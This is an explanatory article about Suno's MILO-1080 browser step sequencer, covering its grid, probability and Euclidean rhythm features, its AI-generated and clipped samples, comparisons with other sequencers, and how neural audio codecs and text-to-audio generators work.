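# MILO-1080, Suno's AI step sequencer

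## What Suno released and the music tools it draws on

MILO-1080, short for "Model-Integrated Loop Orchestrator", is a 16-track step sequencer that runs in a web browser. Suno, an American company whose AI models turn written descriptions into songs, released it in March 2026 as a preview in Suno Labs, the section of its site for experimental tools. A step sequencer divides time into equal steps and plays a sound on each step the user switches on. Musicians mostly use step sequencers to build drum beats and short repeating melodies. MILO-1080's sounds can come from Suno's models, songs the user has already made with Suno, or a built-in synthesizer.

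The exact launch day of MILO-1080 is uncertain, but it was online by 24 March 2026 and may have been available earlier. The earliest dated accounts are from that day, when the music-marketing writer Christopher Wieduwilt published a detailed walkthrough, *How to use Suno MILO-1080* (2026), and the distribution company RouteNote ran a news item, *Suno introduces MILO-1080 step sequencer as it expands its AI music tools*. Suno's *What’s New* has no entry for MILO-1080 between a February update to the company's production software and the release of a new song model, v5.5, on 26 March. *Suno Guide*, an independent reference last revised on 2 December 2026, also reports no mention of it in the company's blog index or help center. Most public information about the instrument comes from outsiders who opened it and described what they saw.

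RouteNote quotes what looks like Suno's own description of MILO-1080 as "quirky, fun-first" and, later in the same list of adjectives, "generative, procedural, sample friendly, MIDI enabled". "Generative" refers to the AI models. "Procedural" usually means that rules or chance, as well as the user's clicks, determine which notes play. The drum beat example below gives the background for the other two terms.

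### The company

Mikey Shulman, Georg Kucsko, Martin Camacho and Keenan Freyberg founded Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts, after working together at Kensho, an AI startup. According to Contrary Research, they first planned to use AI to search and analyse music libraries, but changed course after becoming absorbed in an after-hours project to generate music. In April 2023 they released Bark, an open-source model that turns text into speech and other audio. They released their song generator to the general public on 20 December 2023, through a web application and a plugin for Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

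Most people still use "Suno" to mean the song generator. The user types a prompt describing a song, such as "chill lo-fi beat about rainy mornings", an example from Suno's home page, *Make any song you can imagine*. In under a minute, the model returns a complete recording with vocals, lyrics and instruments. RouteNote reported that more than 2 million people were paying for the service by March 2026. In September, Suno moved to v6, a new generation of models it developed with Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, as Axios reported in *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Meanwhile, lawsuits from other music companies continued.

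With a step sequencer, the user decides hit by hit which sounds play and when, instead of describing a whole song. Before releasing MILO-1080, Suno had bought WavTool, a browser-based production program, and launched its own, Suno Studio, in 2025. MILO-1080 is also for people who want to assemble music themselves, but it is much smaller and more playful than those programs.

### A drum beat in sixteen steps

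One simple pop drum pattern lasts a bar of four beats, with each beat split into four steps, for 16 steps in all. The kick drum, which makes a low thud, plays on steps 1 and 9. The snare, which makes the sharp crack that people clap along to, plays on steps 5 and 13. A closed hi-hat, a pair of small cymbals held together, plays on every odd-numbered step.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
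|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-hat | x | | x | | x | | x | | x | | x | | x | | x | |
| Snare | | | | | x | | | | | | | | x | | | |
| Kick | x | | | | | | | | x | | | | | | | |

Each row is a track, and its pattern consists of the steps that are switched on and their settings, such as loudness. After step 16 the sequencer returns to step 1, so a beat made with twelve clicks repeats until someone stops it. At 120 beats per minute, the bar lasts two seconds and each step lasts an eighth of a second. Moving the second snare hit from step 13 to step 14 therefore delays it by an eighth of a second, which is enough to make a steady beat sound uneven.

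The grid sets only the timing. The sound itself most often comes from a sample, a short piece of recorded or generated audio that an instrument plays back. A sample of one snare hit is a one-shot, which plays once when the sequencer triggers it on step 5. A loop is a longer sample, usually one or more bars, made to repeat in time. An audio recording of the whole two-second beat above, set to repeat, would be a loop.

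With one-shots, the user can still move every hit, but a loop's timing is part of the recording, so the loop has to match the tempo of everything around it. If the sequencer speeds up to 125 beats per minute, its bar shrinks to 1.92 seconds, and the two-second loop runs 0.08 seconds too long on every pass unless software stretches it to fit. This is why Sounds, Suno's separate mode for generating sounds from text, has the user choose a key and tempo for a loop but requires only a prompt for a one-shot, as Suno explains in its release notes.

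The other way to get a drum sound is with a synthesizer, which generates the sound electronically instead of playing back a recording. A low tone that quickly drops in pitch and fades makes a serviceable kick, and a very short burst of noise makes a hi-hat. The user shapes these sounds with controls and can save the settings as a preset.

MIDI is a standard for storing and sending notes and control data. A MIDI file of the beat would contain no audio. It would list twelve notes, with when each one starts and how hard the player struck it. Someone could open the file in another program and assign hand claps to the snare's notes, and the same rhythm would play with claps instead of the snare. An audio recording keeps the exact sound of the snare, but to replace it with claps, someone would first have to separate it from the mix.

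A stem is an audio file that holds one part of a song, such as the drums or the vocals. Suno's song generator produces a finished mix, and the company sells a tool that splits it into as many as 12 stems. Suno describes the stems as time-aligned, meaning that they line up when a producer loads them side by side in a digital audio workstation, or DAW. A DAW, such as Ableton Live, Logic or FL Studio, is a program for recording, arranging, editing and mixing music on many tracks. The drum beat might occupy one track or several, with the bass line and vocals on others.

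MILO-1080 draws on nearly all of these. Wieduwilt recommends using it as a sketch pad, which means building the beat there, exporting it as MIDI or as WAV (an uncompressed audio format), and finishing the piece in a DAW. A WAV file preserves the sounds Suno's models generated, which exist nowhere else, while a MIDI file contains only the pattern, which can still be edited.

### Where the grid came from

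Step sequencers began as hardware with no screen and no stored audio. Analogue sequencers of the 1970s, such as the ARP 1601, used voltages to control a connected synthesizer. The player set a knob for each step, and the knob's voltage determined the pitch, while a second signal, the gate, started and stopped the note. Behringer announced a copy of the 1601 in November 2026, priced at $279, and Synthtopia's *Behringer 1601 Sequencer (ARP Clone) First Look* (2026) describes a sequence of 16 steps that the player can also split into two independent runs of eight. The voltages can also control things other than pitch, and the copy has a wider, unquantized range for sweeping a synthesizer's filter, the circuit that makes a tone brighter or duller.

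Korg sold the SQ-10 step sequencer as a companion to its 1978 MS-20 synthesizer. The SQ-10's present-day descendant, described on Korg's product page *SQ-1*, has two rows of eight steps.

Drum machines put the step sequencer and the sounds in the same box. Roland's TR-808 (1980) has a row of 16 buttons along its front edge. The player selects a drum, presses the buttons for the steps where it should sound, then selects the next drum. Each drum's pattern corresponds to one row of the table above. Later machines have more buttons. The Korg sequencer that Vincent reviewed in *Korg SQ-64* (2021) has 64 pads, so each step of a longer sequence can have its own button.

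MILO-1080's main screen is a grid of coloured rows, which will be familiar to anyone who has used a step sequencer. Suno openly acknowledges drawing on older tools, at least for its production software generally. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches Studio 2.0 with MIDI support, an AI chat bar* quotes a post by Henry Phipps, who manages the Studio product, placing step sequencers, along with guitars and drum machines, in "a long lineage of pre-AI music technology" that many musicians rely on. MILO-1080 differs from earlier sequencers mainly in where its sounds can come from.

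Each track takes its sound from one of three sources, which the interface labels GEN, CLIP and SYN. With GEN, the user types a prompt and Suno's AI generates a matching sample. With CLIP, the user selects part of a song already in their Suno library to play as a sample. With SYN, the track plays the built-in synthesizer. In the beat above, the kick could be a synthesized thud, the snare a generated "slammed car door", and the hi-hat a tick cut from an earlier Suno song.

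### Who could use it, and whether anyone still can

Early commentators agreed that Suno had experienced users in mind. Kieron Donoghue, who built a prototype for tracking the popularity of Suno songs, told the trade site Music Ally that a step sequencer is "not a tool for casual users", a remark that RouteNote repeated. In *If you're using AI as a music-making tool*, the broadcaster Alan Cross went further and advised people who do not know what a step sequencer is not to use this one, because it requires some professional knowledge of production. That advice seems too strict, since a drum beat takes twelve clicks and children make beats on toy drum machines. Production experience matters more afterwards, when the user has to balance the tracks or move the result into a DAW.

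Accounts of who could open the tool conflict. Wieduwilt wrote that it required Pro, the cheaper of Suno's two paid plans at the time. He said free users could not open it, but his guide is inconsistent about whether they could see the Labs section. In *Suno takes another step into music production with AI step sequencer MILO-1080*, MusicRadar's tech editor describes using the sequencer and trying its automatic pattern generator. The only thing he could not test was generating sounds, because that required paid credits.

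Suno charges credits for each generation. The help page *What type of plan do I have?* listed 50 credits a day for free accounts, 2,500 a month for Pro subscribers and 10,000 a month for subscribers to the more expensive Premier plan. The MusicRadar editor does not say whether he had a free account. If he did, he would have had credits to use, so the obstacle was probably his plan rather than an empty balance. That would match the Sounds mode, which Suno restricts to paying subscribers. His report deserves more weight here than Wieduwilt's, since he had evidently opened the tool but could not generate a sound. Most likely, the sequencer was open to free accounts, at least for a time, but generation was not. Suno may also have changed the rule between the two reports, as Wieduwilt warned that plan requirements for an experimental feature could change.

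It is harder to establish whether Suno still offers MILO-1080. The company has since added a third paid plan, Platinum, and *Suno Guide* gives the monthly prices in late November 2026 as $10 for Pro, $30 for Premier and $120 for Platinum. Its plan comparison does not list MILO-1080, and its list of credit charges has no price for a sound made with the sequencer. Suno has also retired every song model that was running in March and has not said publicly what that meant for MILO-1080. There is a faint sign of a following in Suno's *SDC*, a playlist of 29 songs from a Discord contest. The playlist is titled "Friends with MILO" but does not mention the instrument. Suno's release notes record neither a launch nor a withdrawal, and the last firm evidence that anyone could open MILO-1080 is the coverage that followed its release.

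## Programming patterns on the step grid

Wieduwilt's walkthrough and the MusicRadar review give the most detail on how the sequencer works. The grid has up to 16 rows, one for each track, with a bar of playback controls across the top. Each row has 16 steps by default, so a full grid contains 256 cells. Wieduwilt suggests using tracks 1 to 4 for drums, 5 and 6 for bass, 7 to 10 for melodies and the last six for background textures. This layout is only for organisation, since any track can use any of the three sound sources.

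### Setting a step

Clicking a cell switches its step on. Dragging up or down on the cell then changes the step's velocity, the MIDI term for how hard a player strikes a note. MIDI stores velocity as a number from 1 to 127, and most instruments play higher numbers more loudly. Drummers often play the hi-hat more softly between beats, which makes the beat easier to feel. Lowering the hi-hat's velocity on steps 3, 7, 11 and 15 has the same effect in the simple pop beat described earlier.

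When the user hovers over a cell, small badges show its pitch, probability and any condition attached to it. To write a melody, the user switches the track to note mode and moves steps up and down. On tracks that use the built-in synthesizer, the vertical positions have note names and octave numbers, such as C3. Wieduwilt writes that note mode also handles chords, so a step can presumably hold several notes at once, but he does not give a limit.

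### Leaving steps to chance

The probability setting controls how often an active step plays. If the user sets all eight hi-hat steps in the pop beat to 60%, each pass has 4.8 hits on average. If the sequencer makes a separate random draw for every step, about 72% of passes will have four, five or six hits, and about 1.7% will have all eight. At 120 beats per minute, a pass lasts two seconds, so the complete hi-hat part would play about once every two minutes.

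That is rather loose for a hi-hat meant to keep time. Wieduwilt recommends leaving the main kicks and snares at 100% and using lower probabilities for hi-hats and other percussion. A user can also split the hi-hat part, leaving the four hits on the beats at 100% and setting only the four between them to 60%. This raises the average to 6.4 hits per pass, and all eight hits play in 13% of passes.

This is random chance and needs no trained model. For each step, the software can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and play the sound if the number is below 0.6. The result does not depend on the style of the music or on what the other tracks are playing. Suno has not published the code, but the behaviour Wieduwilt describes does not require anything more elaborate.

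Conventional music programs have the same feature. *Cubase 14* (Walden, 2025) demonstrates it with a two-bar hi-hat pattern in Cubase, a long-established DAW. Cubase has one random setting for whether a note plays and another for its velocity. Having both is useful because Wieduwilt's claim that probability "creates humanization" is only partly convincing. A drummer repeating a groove mostly varies the loudness and exact timing of the hits. Dropping hits at random sounds more like improvising, so a user who wants a human feel will probably get better results by adjusting velocities.

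Wieduwilt mentions the badges for conditions but doesn't list the available conditions. On other sequencers, a condition is usually a fixed rule, such as "play on every fourth pass". A step with that rule plays as often, on average, as one with a 25% probability, but at regular intervals. A step set to 25% has a 32% chance of staying silent for four passes in a row, so someone who wants a cymbal crash at the end of every fourth bar needs a condition.

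### Tempo, swing and fills

The tempo runs from 40 to 300 beats per minute, and the user can set it by tapping a button in time with other music. A step's length in milliseconds is 60,000 divided by the tempo and then by the number of steps in each beat. It is unclear how many steps MILO-1080 puts in a beat, because Wieduwilt gives the default as 16 steps at "1/4 note timing". Taken literally, this means each step lasts a quarter note, or one full beat, but he may have meant a quarter of a beat, which is a sixteenth note.

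| Tempo | Sixteenth-note step | 16 of them | Quarter-note step | 16 of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 BPM | 375 ms | 6 s | 1,500 ms | 24 s |
| 120 BPM | 125 ms | 2 s | 500 ms | 8 s |
| 300 BPM | 50 ms | 0.8 s | 200 ms | 3.2 s |

The literal reading is possible, because some sequencers have steps that long. Korg's SQ-1 mkII, a hardware sequencer due on sale on 7 December 2026, has quarter-, eighth- and sixteenth-note settings, according to Synthtopia's *KORG SQ-1 mkII Adds MIDI In, Transposition & Custom Scales* (2026). But quarter notes would be a very odd default for a drum grid. The pop beat would take eight seconds at 120 beats per minute, with four seconds between snare hits. Even at 300, the fastest tempo available, the steps would be only as fast as sixteenth notes at 75.

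Sixteenth notes are therefore much more likely. They would also fit Wieduwilt's remark that the layout follows familiar drum machines and software sequencers, where 16 steps normally fill one bar. Anyone with access to the instrument could check this by setting the tempo to 60 and timing one pass, which would last 4 seconds with sixteenth-note steps and 16 seconds with quarter-note steps.

The Swing slider gives a pattern a shuffling feel. Swing normally delays every second step, so the first step in each pair lasts longer than the second. Many sequencers express the amount as the first step's share of the pair. At 120 beats per minute, a pair of sixteenth-note steps lasts 250 milliseconds. At 50% swing, both steps last 125 milliseconds. At 67%, the first lasts about 167 milliseconds, so the second sound arrives about 42 milliseconds late. Wieduwilt does not give the scale of MILO-1080's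 slider. Ordinary swing would have no effect on the pop beat, because every hit falls on an odd-numbered step. The user would hear it only after adding a hit on an even-numbered step, such as an extra kick on step 8.

A FILL button sits next to the tempo controls. A fill is a short burst of extra or different hits that a drummer plays to lead from one part of a song into the next. Wieduwilt writes that the button triggers fill patterns but doesn't say whether the user programs them or the software supplies them. Some drum machines let the user mark certain steps to play only while a fill button is on. MILO-1080's conditions could include such a rule, though no published account confirms it.

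### Spreading hits evenly

MusicRadar's reviewer was pleased to find Euclidean sequencing in MILO-1080, and Wieduwilt also recommends the instrument for Euclidean patterns, but neither explains the controls. A Euclidean rhythm spreads a chosen number of hits as evenly as possible over a chosen number of steps. Four hits divide 16 steps exactly, so they fall on steps 1, 5, 9 and 13, which gives the steady kick drum of house music. All three parts of the pop beat are Euclidean too. The hi-hat plays 8 hits in 16 steps, the kick plays 2, and the snare plays the kick's pattern four steps later.

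Three hits in eight steps take more work, because eight does not divide by three. A method by Eric Bjorklund, which Demaine, Gomez-Martin and colleagues (2007), in *The Distance Geometry of Music*, explain, starts with all the hits followed by all the rests. It then repeatedly attaches the leftover groups at the end to the groups at the front. With x for a hit and a dot for a rest, it goes like this:

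1. Start with three hits and five rests: `[x] [x] [x] [.] [.] [.] [.] [.]`
2. Attach a rest to each hit, which leaves two rests over: `[x.] [x.] [x.] [.] [.]`
3. Attach those two rests to the first two groups: `[x..] [x..] [x.]`

Only one odd group remains, so the method stops. The joined groups form `x..x..x.`, with hits on steps 1, 4 and 7. The gaps are 3, 3 and 2 steps, with the last gap running to the start of the next pass. Musicians call this rhythm the tresillo, and it is common in Cuban music.

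Five hits in 16 steps leave eleven rests. Attaching one rest to each hit uses five, and attaching a second uses five more. This makes five groups of `x..` and leaves one rest, which goes at the end. The hits fall on steps 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, with gaps of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4.

The name comes from Euclid's ancient method for finding the largest number that divides two others. It divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder and repeats. Sixteen divided by five leaves one, just as the grouping above leaves one rest. Bjorklund developed his method for a neutron source, a type of particle accelerator, whose timing system had to switch on equipment during a given number of time slots, spaced as evenly as possible. He described it in two technical notes in 2003. The computer scientist Godfried Toussaint connected it with music in a 2005 paper, *The Euclidean Algorithm Generates Traditional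 Musical Rhythms*. *On The Euclidean Algorithm* (2022) gives another way to calculate the same patterns, without recursion, the repeated regrouping in Bjorklund's method.

Demaine and colleagues give "as evenly as possible" an exact meaning. They place the steps around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and add up the straight-line distances between every pair of hits. They prove that Euclidean rhythms, and no others, reach the largest possible total. On a circle with a radius of 1, the tresillo's three distances add up to about 5.11, while hits on steps 1, 3 and 5 give only 4.83. Distances measured along the edge of the circle would not distinguish the two rhythms, because both add up to eight steps.

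*Euclidean rhythm with palindromic rests* (2023) notes that starting a Euclidean rhythm from a different point gives another Euclidean rhythm. The starting point changes how the rhythm lines up with the beat. If the five-hit pattern begins on its third hit, the gaps become 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3, and the hits land on steps 1, 4, 7, 11 and 14. This is the bossa nova rhythm, which Demaine and colleagues rank as the most even of six well-known African and Latin American patterns.

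Their second most even pattern, the son clave, is not Euclidean, but a user can make it from the bossa nova by moving the last hit from step 14 to step 13. The first three hits of the clave are three steps apart, which creates tension against the four-step beat. The final hit falls on the fourth beat and releases that tension. Moving the hit makes the rhythm less even but arguably more satisfying. Euclidean patterns quickly give a user something usable, but editing them by hand may still produce the best results.

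The same research suggests a better way to thin out a pattern than giving every hit the same probability. In the five-hit pattern that starts on step 1, each hit comes three steps after the last. Removing the hit on step 13, then the one on step 10, leaves the remaining hits three steps apart. Demaine and colleagues call this kind of orderly removal shelling and propose it as a possible technique for improvising drummers. A MILO-1080 user could approximate it by giving step 13 the lowest probability and step 10 the next lowest. With equal probabilities, the sequencer is just as likely to drop a hit from the middle and break up the spacing.

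### Ten patches and a song

The sequencer has ten patches, A to J, each of which holds separate patterns for all 16 tracks. Switching between patches takes no rendering time. Wieduwilt suggests a sparse introduction in A, a verse with full drums and bass in B, a build-up in C, the chorus in D and a quieter break in E. The user can program these by hand or have the Idea Generator fill them. The sequencer plays the patches in order when the Loop button and auto-advance are on.

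Wieduwilt describes this as a full song arrangement, but at 120 beats per minute the ten patches would have to repeat to fill a three-minute song. If each patch is one bar of sixteenth-note steps, playing all ten once takes 20 seconds, so each would have to play nine times on average. Even with quarter-note steps, playing all ten once would take only 80 seconds.

Anything song-length therefore needs repeats. Users probably set them in the Song window, where they can arrange multiple sequences, according to MusicRadar's reviewer. He does not describe its controls, and Wieduwilt does not mention the window. The window may have a setting for how many times each patch plays, or users may place the same patch in the order several times.

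The patch system also has a drawback when only one part changes. If the bass line is different in the second verse, the user needs another patch in which the other 15 tracks stay the same. Some programs attach alternatives to individual parts instead. In Fender's Studio Pro, for example, a pattern can contain many variations, and the user switches between them while arranging. MILO-1080's approach is simpler and makes large changes quick, since one click can replace the entire verse with the chorus.

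### Mixing and exporting

The SEQ button switches between the step grid and the mixer, where each track has a volume fader and a pan control for placing it to the left or right. A mute button silences the track, and a solo button silences all the others. The fader changes the loudness of every hit on a track, so a user who wants to quiet a single snare hit lowers its velocity instead. The user can also open the effects from the mixer.

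Users can export music as WAV or MIDI, though Wieduwilt warns that MIDI export may depend on the user's plan. It is unclear whether the monthly song download limits Suno introduced in September 2026 apply to either format. Users can also save a snapshot to reopen the session later, and Wieduwilt advises saving one before exporting.

Neither WAV nor MIDI exports can store a probability setting. A WAV file contains only what played on that pass. A standard MIDI file cannot specify that a note should sound 60% of the time, so the software must write either all eight hi-hat notes or only those from one pass. No reviewer has reported which it does. A snapshot should preserve the probabilities because it is meant to restore the session, but it is useful only while Suno keeps MILO-1080 online. It would be wise to export WAV and MIDI versions of any important work as well.

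Wieduwilt describes the WAV export as a single mix and does not mention separate track files, which a producer would want for further mixing in a DAW. Soloing and exporting each track in turn might work if the export follows the solo buttons.

Users can also load MIDI files and their own samples, according to MusicRadar. *Suno Guide* also lists standard MIDI input and output for connecting hardware, which would let someone play MILO-1080 from a keyboard or use its grid to control a synthesizer. However, no first-hand account confirms the hardware connection, which isn't needed to load or export MIDI files.

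### Whether other sequencers do the same

MusicRadar's reviewer found MILO-1080 more sophisticated than expected, but concluded that, apart from the generative features, "there's nothing here you can't find elsewhere". Ableton Live, one of the most popular DAWs for electronic music, is a useful comparison because version 13, which entered public beta in November 2026, has a new step sequencer. Kirn tried it in *Ableton Live 13 hands-on* (2026), and Synthtopia's *Ableton Announces Live 13, Adding Step Sequencing, ARA 2 Support* (2026) gives a longer list of functions.

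The closest hardware match is ADEPT, a touchscreen sequencer that its maker, AARM, began funding through Kickstarter the same month. Synthtopia's *ADEPT Turns MIDI Sequencing Into an Interconnected Musical System* (2026) describes 12 tracks, each with three "playheads" that can read the same pattern at different speeds or in different directions. A dash in the table means that the published descriptions do not mention the function.

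| | MILO-1080 | Live 13 step sequencer | ADEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 16 | One row for each drum sound | 12, with three playheads each |
| Pattern length | 16 steps by default | 16 by default, up to 128, separate for each row | Separate for each playhead |
| Velocity and pitch for each step | Yes | Yes | — |
| Probability for each step | Yes | Yes | — |
| Conditions | Yes, types unknown | — | Yes |
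| Swing | One slider | Separate for each row | — |
| Repeated hits within a step | — | Yes | Yes |
| Playing backwards | — | Yes | Yes |
| Euclidean rhythms | Yes | — | Yes |
| Building a song | Ten patches, Song window | Live's clips and timeline | Arranging and transition tools |
| Mixer | Volume, pan, mute, solo | Live's full mixer | Mixing tools for performance |
| Source of sounds | Generated samples, Suno songs, synthesizer | Live's instruments and samples | Connected instruments |

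Live allows much more detailed patterns than MILO-1080. It can shift a single step slightly off the grid, which helps create the human timing that probability does not provide. Its rows can also have different lengths, so a 12-step row and a 16-step row that start together go out of alignment and line up again after 48 steps, or six seconds at 120 beats per minute. Wieduwilt recommends MILO-1080 for this sort of layered rhythm but does not describe a way to change the length of one track.

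Live 13 and ADEPT appeared months after MusicRadar's review, so they are not evidence that the verdict was right in March. Older products are better evidence. Walden's Cubase demonstration, from August 2025, predates the review and covers probability. Earlier in 2025, 1010music announced the Bento, a portable sampler and sequencer. Sound On Sound's *SUPERBOOTH 2025* (2025) lists its features as eight tracks, step sequencing with probability, scenes for different parts of a song, volume and pan controls, and effects. This one device covers much of what MILO-1080 does with samples.

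Euclidean rhythms are less common in these feature lists. Besides ADEPT, the Midicake UNA has a related feature that mutes notes in Euclidean patterns, along with swing and probability, according to Synthtopia's *Midicake UNA Combines Generative Sequencing With Hands-On MIDI Control* (2026). A Euclidean generator only saves time, since anyone can enter the same five hits by hand on any 16-step grid.

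The reviewer was therefore right about MILO-1080's functions, but its practical advantage is that it offers them all in a browser tab, with nothing to install and with access to the user's Suno songs. Wieduwilt writes that no other step sequencer connects directly to a library of AI-generated music. This is convenient, although a user could also download a song and load part of it into a sampler like the Bento.

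Generating from a text description is not unique to MILO-1080. Conceptual Machines' *Step Sequencer* documents a tool that fills its grid with notes when the user types a description such as "acid techno bassline". The tool sends those notes to a separate instrument, whereas a GEN track in MILO-1080 uses the description to create the sound.

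## Making samples from text prompts and from existing Suno songs

In GEN mode, the user types a description and MILO-1080 generates a sample for the track. The active steps in the grid then play it like any other sample. Wieduwilt recommends the mode for textures that sample packs don't contain, for experimental instruments, and for layers that should sound different from standard samples. This is sensible advice, because producers already have thousands of recordings of ordinary snares to choose from, but far fewer of unusual ones.

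It is hard to judge how well GEN works, because MusicRadar's editor could not generate anything and Wieduwilt explains the mode without giving an example of a prompt and the sound it produced. Neither gives a maximum sample length or says whether the user gets several versions. It is also unclear whether the user can choose between a one-shot and a loop other than by asking in the prompt.

MusicRadar reports that generating sounds takes paid credits, but not how many. For comparison, Suno says 50 credits are enough for ten songs, or five credits each. If a sample cost the same, one attempt for each of the 16 tracks would use 80 credits. Four attempts per track would use 320, about an eighth of a Pro subscriber's monthly 2,500. The real price may be lower, because a half-second drum hit takes much less computing than a three-minute song, but Suno can set whatever price it likes.

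### Cutting a sample out of a song

In CLIP mode, the user searches their Suno library, opens a song and marks a region to use as the track's sample. The region can be a single drum hit, a few notes of a melody or a whole bar that loops. MusicRadar mentions credits only for generating sounds, so using CLIP on an existing song is probably free.

A song is a finished mix, so a region cut around one snare hit also contains any bass and vocals playing at that moment, and the sequencer will repeat all of it on every step. The cleanest hits come from places where the drums play alone, such as an introduction or a break. Otherwise the user has to separate the drums first. Besides the 12-stem tool described earlier, Suno offers Premier subscribers an "Advanced Split" that can extract any of nearly 100 instruments. No source shows that CLIP can open the separated parts directly, but MILO-1080 accepts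 the user's own audio files, so someone could download the drum stem, cut out a hit and load it.

A loop cut from a song also has to match the sequencer's tempo. Suno Studio can stretch library audio to fit a project's tempo, but nobody has reported the same function in MILO-1080, so the safest approach is to set the sequencer to the song's tempo. This doesn't work when the user combines loops from songs with different tempos.

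MILO-1080's Sample Lab panel, labeled "MILO-1080 SAMPLE ENGINE v1" in the interface, is for building a whole kit and holds up to 16 samples. Load Pack opens ready-made collections, while Create Pack lets the user search the library and mark regions in any song, so one kit can combine a kick from one song with a snare from another. Each filled slot shows its sample's waveform. Wieduwilt doesn't explain how the slots connect to the tracks. There are as many slots as tracks, which suggests one slot per track, but a single track may also be able to play several.

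Suno confusingly has another feature called Sample, which gives a section of audio to a song model as the starting point for new music. One example request in Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026) is to sample a riff at 0:45, isolate the guitar and build a beat around it. With CLIP, by contrast, the listener hears the selected audio itself.

### The separate Sounds mode

Before MILO-1080, Suno already had a tool called Sounds for making samples from text. Suno's release notes list it next to the February 2026 update to Suno Studio. The user opens Sounds from the Custom menu on Suno's Create page, describes a sound and chooses One Shot or Loop. The user can also set the tempo and key. Suno returns two samples for each prompt. Its suggestions include a crisp hip-hop snare, a tight clap and a "deep 808 kick drum one shot", which refers to the Roland TR-808's low, booming kick.

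Suno advises users to keep prompts short and specific, and to use familiar words for sounds, such as "whoosh" or "rumble". If a result is too short or too long, users can put a duration in the prompt. Suno warns that a request for a bongo loop may produce a full musical arrangement, and that "coffee shop ambiance" may produce lo-fi music instead of the sound of a café. To get the café sounds, it suggests asking for background chatter and clinking cups.

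GEN probably uses the same system as Sounds, though no source shows this. Wieduwilt writes only that GEN connects to Suno's "AI generation engine", and MusicRadar says only that the samples come from prompting Suno's models. But both tools turn a text description into a short piece of audio, both were reserved for paying users as far as is known, and Sounds was only weeks old when MILO-1080 came out. Suno would have had little reason to build a second generator for a small experimental project. Even so, GEN may not have the same settings or return two results.

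A user who needs a loop at an exact tempo may therefore be better off making it in Sounds, which has a documented tempo setting, and loading the file into MILO-1080. Sounds is still in beta, so it is worth checking the loop's length before building a pattern around it.

### How a prompt becomes audio

Suno has not published how either tool works, but researchers have documented many similar systems. Digital audio is a list of numbers, each giving the position of the sound wave at one instant. At a sampling rate of 24 kHz, one second of audio takes 24,000 numbers. Early neural networks predicted these numbers one by one, which was slow. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) explains that most current systems compress the audio first. They use a codec, which consists of an encoder that turns a recording into a much shorter description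 and a decoder that turns the description back into sound. Developers train the codec on real recordings, then train a separate model, the generator, to write new descriptions that match a prompt.

Meta's EnCodec is a commonly used codec. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes an encoder that turns every 320 values of 24 kHz audio into one frame, or 75 frames per second. Each frame starts as a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the sound at that moment. EnCodec compares the vector with a codebook, a learned table of 1,024 standard vectors, and records the position of the closest one as a token. The match is rarely exact, so EnCodec subtracts the chosen vector, looks up the remainder in another codebook, and repeats the process with what is left.

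The same procedure works on a single number, such as 7.38. Suppose three codebooks contain whole numbers, tenths and hundredths, respectively. The closest whole number is 7, which leaves 0.38. The closest tenth is 0.4, which leaves −0.02, and the last codebook has an exact match for that. The decoder adds 7, 0.4 and −0.02 to get 7.38. Without the last token, it would still get 7.4.

With eight codebooks, each frame becomes eight tokens and each second becomes 600. Choosing one of 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so a second of audio needs 6,000 bits, or 6 kbps. The same second stored as ordinary 16-bit audio takes 64 times as many bits. *SoundStream* (2021), which introduced this layered method for neural codecs, gives the same example of 75 frames a second with 80 bits each. A single codebook covering all 80 bits would need 2^80 entries, more than a trillion trillion, while eight codebooks need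 8,192 in total.

| Audio | Length | Values at 24 kHz | Frames | Tokens at 6 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth-note step at 120 BPM | 0.125 s | 3,000 | about 9 | 75 |
| One second | 1 s | 24,000 | 75 | 600 |
| One bar at 120 BPM | 2 s | 48,000 | 150 | 1,200 |
| A three-minute song | 180 s | 4,320,000 | 13,500 | 108,000 |

The generator also needs the prompt as numbers. These can come from a text encoder or from a model trained to give a recording and its description similar numbers. One such model, MuLan, was trained on 44 million recordings. The generator uses the numbers throughout generation, so "tight clap" and "ocean waves" produce different audio. Two common generation methods are autoregression and diffusion.

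An autoregressive model generates the tokens in order. It uses the prompt and the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Because each pick is random, the same prompt can produce a different kick drum each time.

MusicGen, Meta's open text-to-music model, for example, uses a codec with 50 frames per second and four tokens per frame. Predicting every token separately would take 6,000 steps for a 30-second clip. MusicGen predicts four tokens at each step, one from each codebook, with each codebook running one frame behind the one before it. A clip therefore takes three more steps than it has frames, or 1,503 for 30 seconds. At the same frame rate, a half-second drum hit would take 28 steps.

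Diffusion usually works on continuous vectors, called latents, instead of tokens. During training, the model receives real latents mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. To make a new clip, it starts with pure noise for the clip's full length and removes the noise over a series of steps, so all parts of the clip take shape together. A longer clip needs more computation per step but not more steps.

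Many diffusion models also exaggerate the prompt's influence. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then combines the two predictions using a weight, w:

`prediction = without + w × (with − without)`

If w is 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt. A higher value brings the sound closer to the description but makes the results less varied. Someone who needs an ordinary clap would therefore want a higher value than someone looking for unexpected sounds. Sounds has no control for w, and no one has reported one in GEN.

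Neither method is clearly better. Modrzejewski and colleagues know of only one comparison that used the same training data and architecture for both, and it found neither better overall. Many newer systems combine the two, with an autoregressive model planning the music and a diffusion model, or a closely related model, producing the detailed sound.

### What Suno has said about its models

Bark, Suno's early open-source generator, offers the most detailed public view of a Suno model. Hugging Face describes it as a chain of three transformers, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. The first turns text into "semantic" tokens, a rough outline of the audio. The second uses that outline to predict coarse tokens, which come from EnCodec's first two codebooks, and the third fills in all eight codebooks. Coqui's *Bark*, part of the documentation for a speech toolkit, lists a sampling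 rate of 24 kHz and 75 frames per second. A second of Bark audio therefore has 600 tokens, the same number as in the table, built up from about 50 semantic tokens and then 150 coarse ones.

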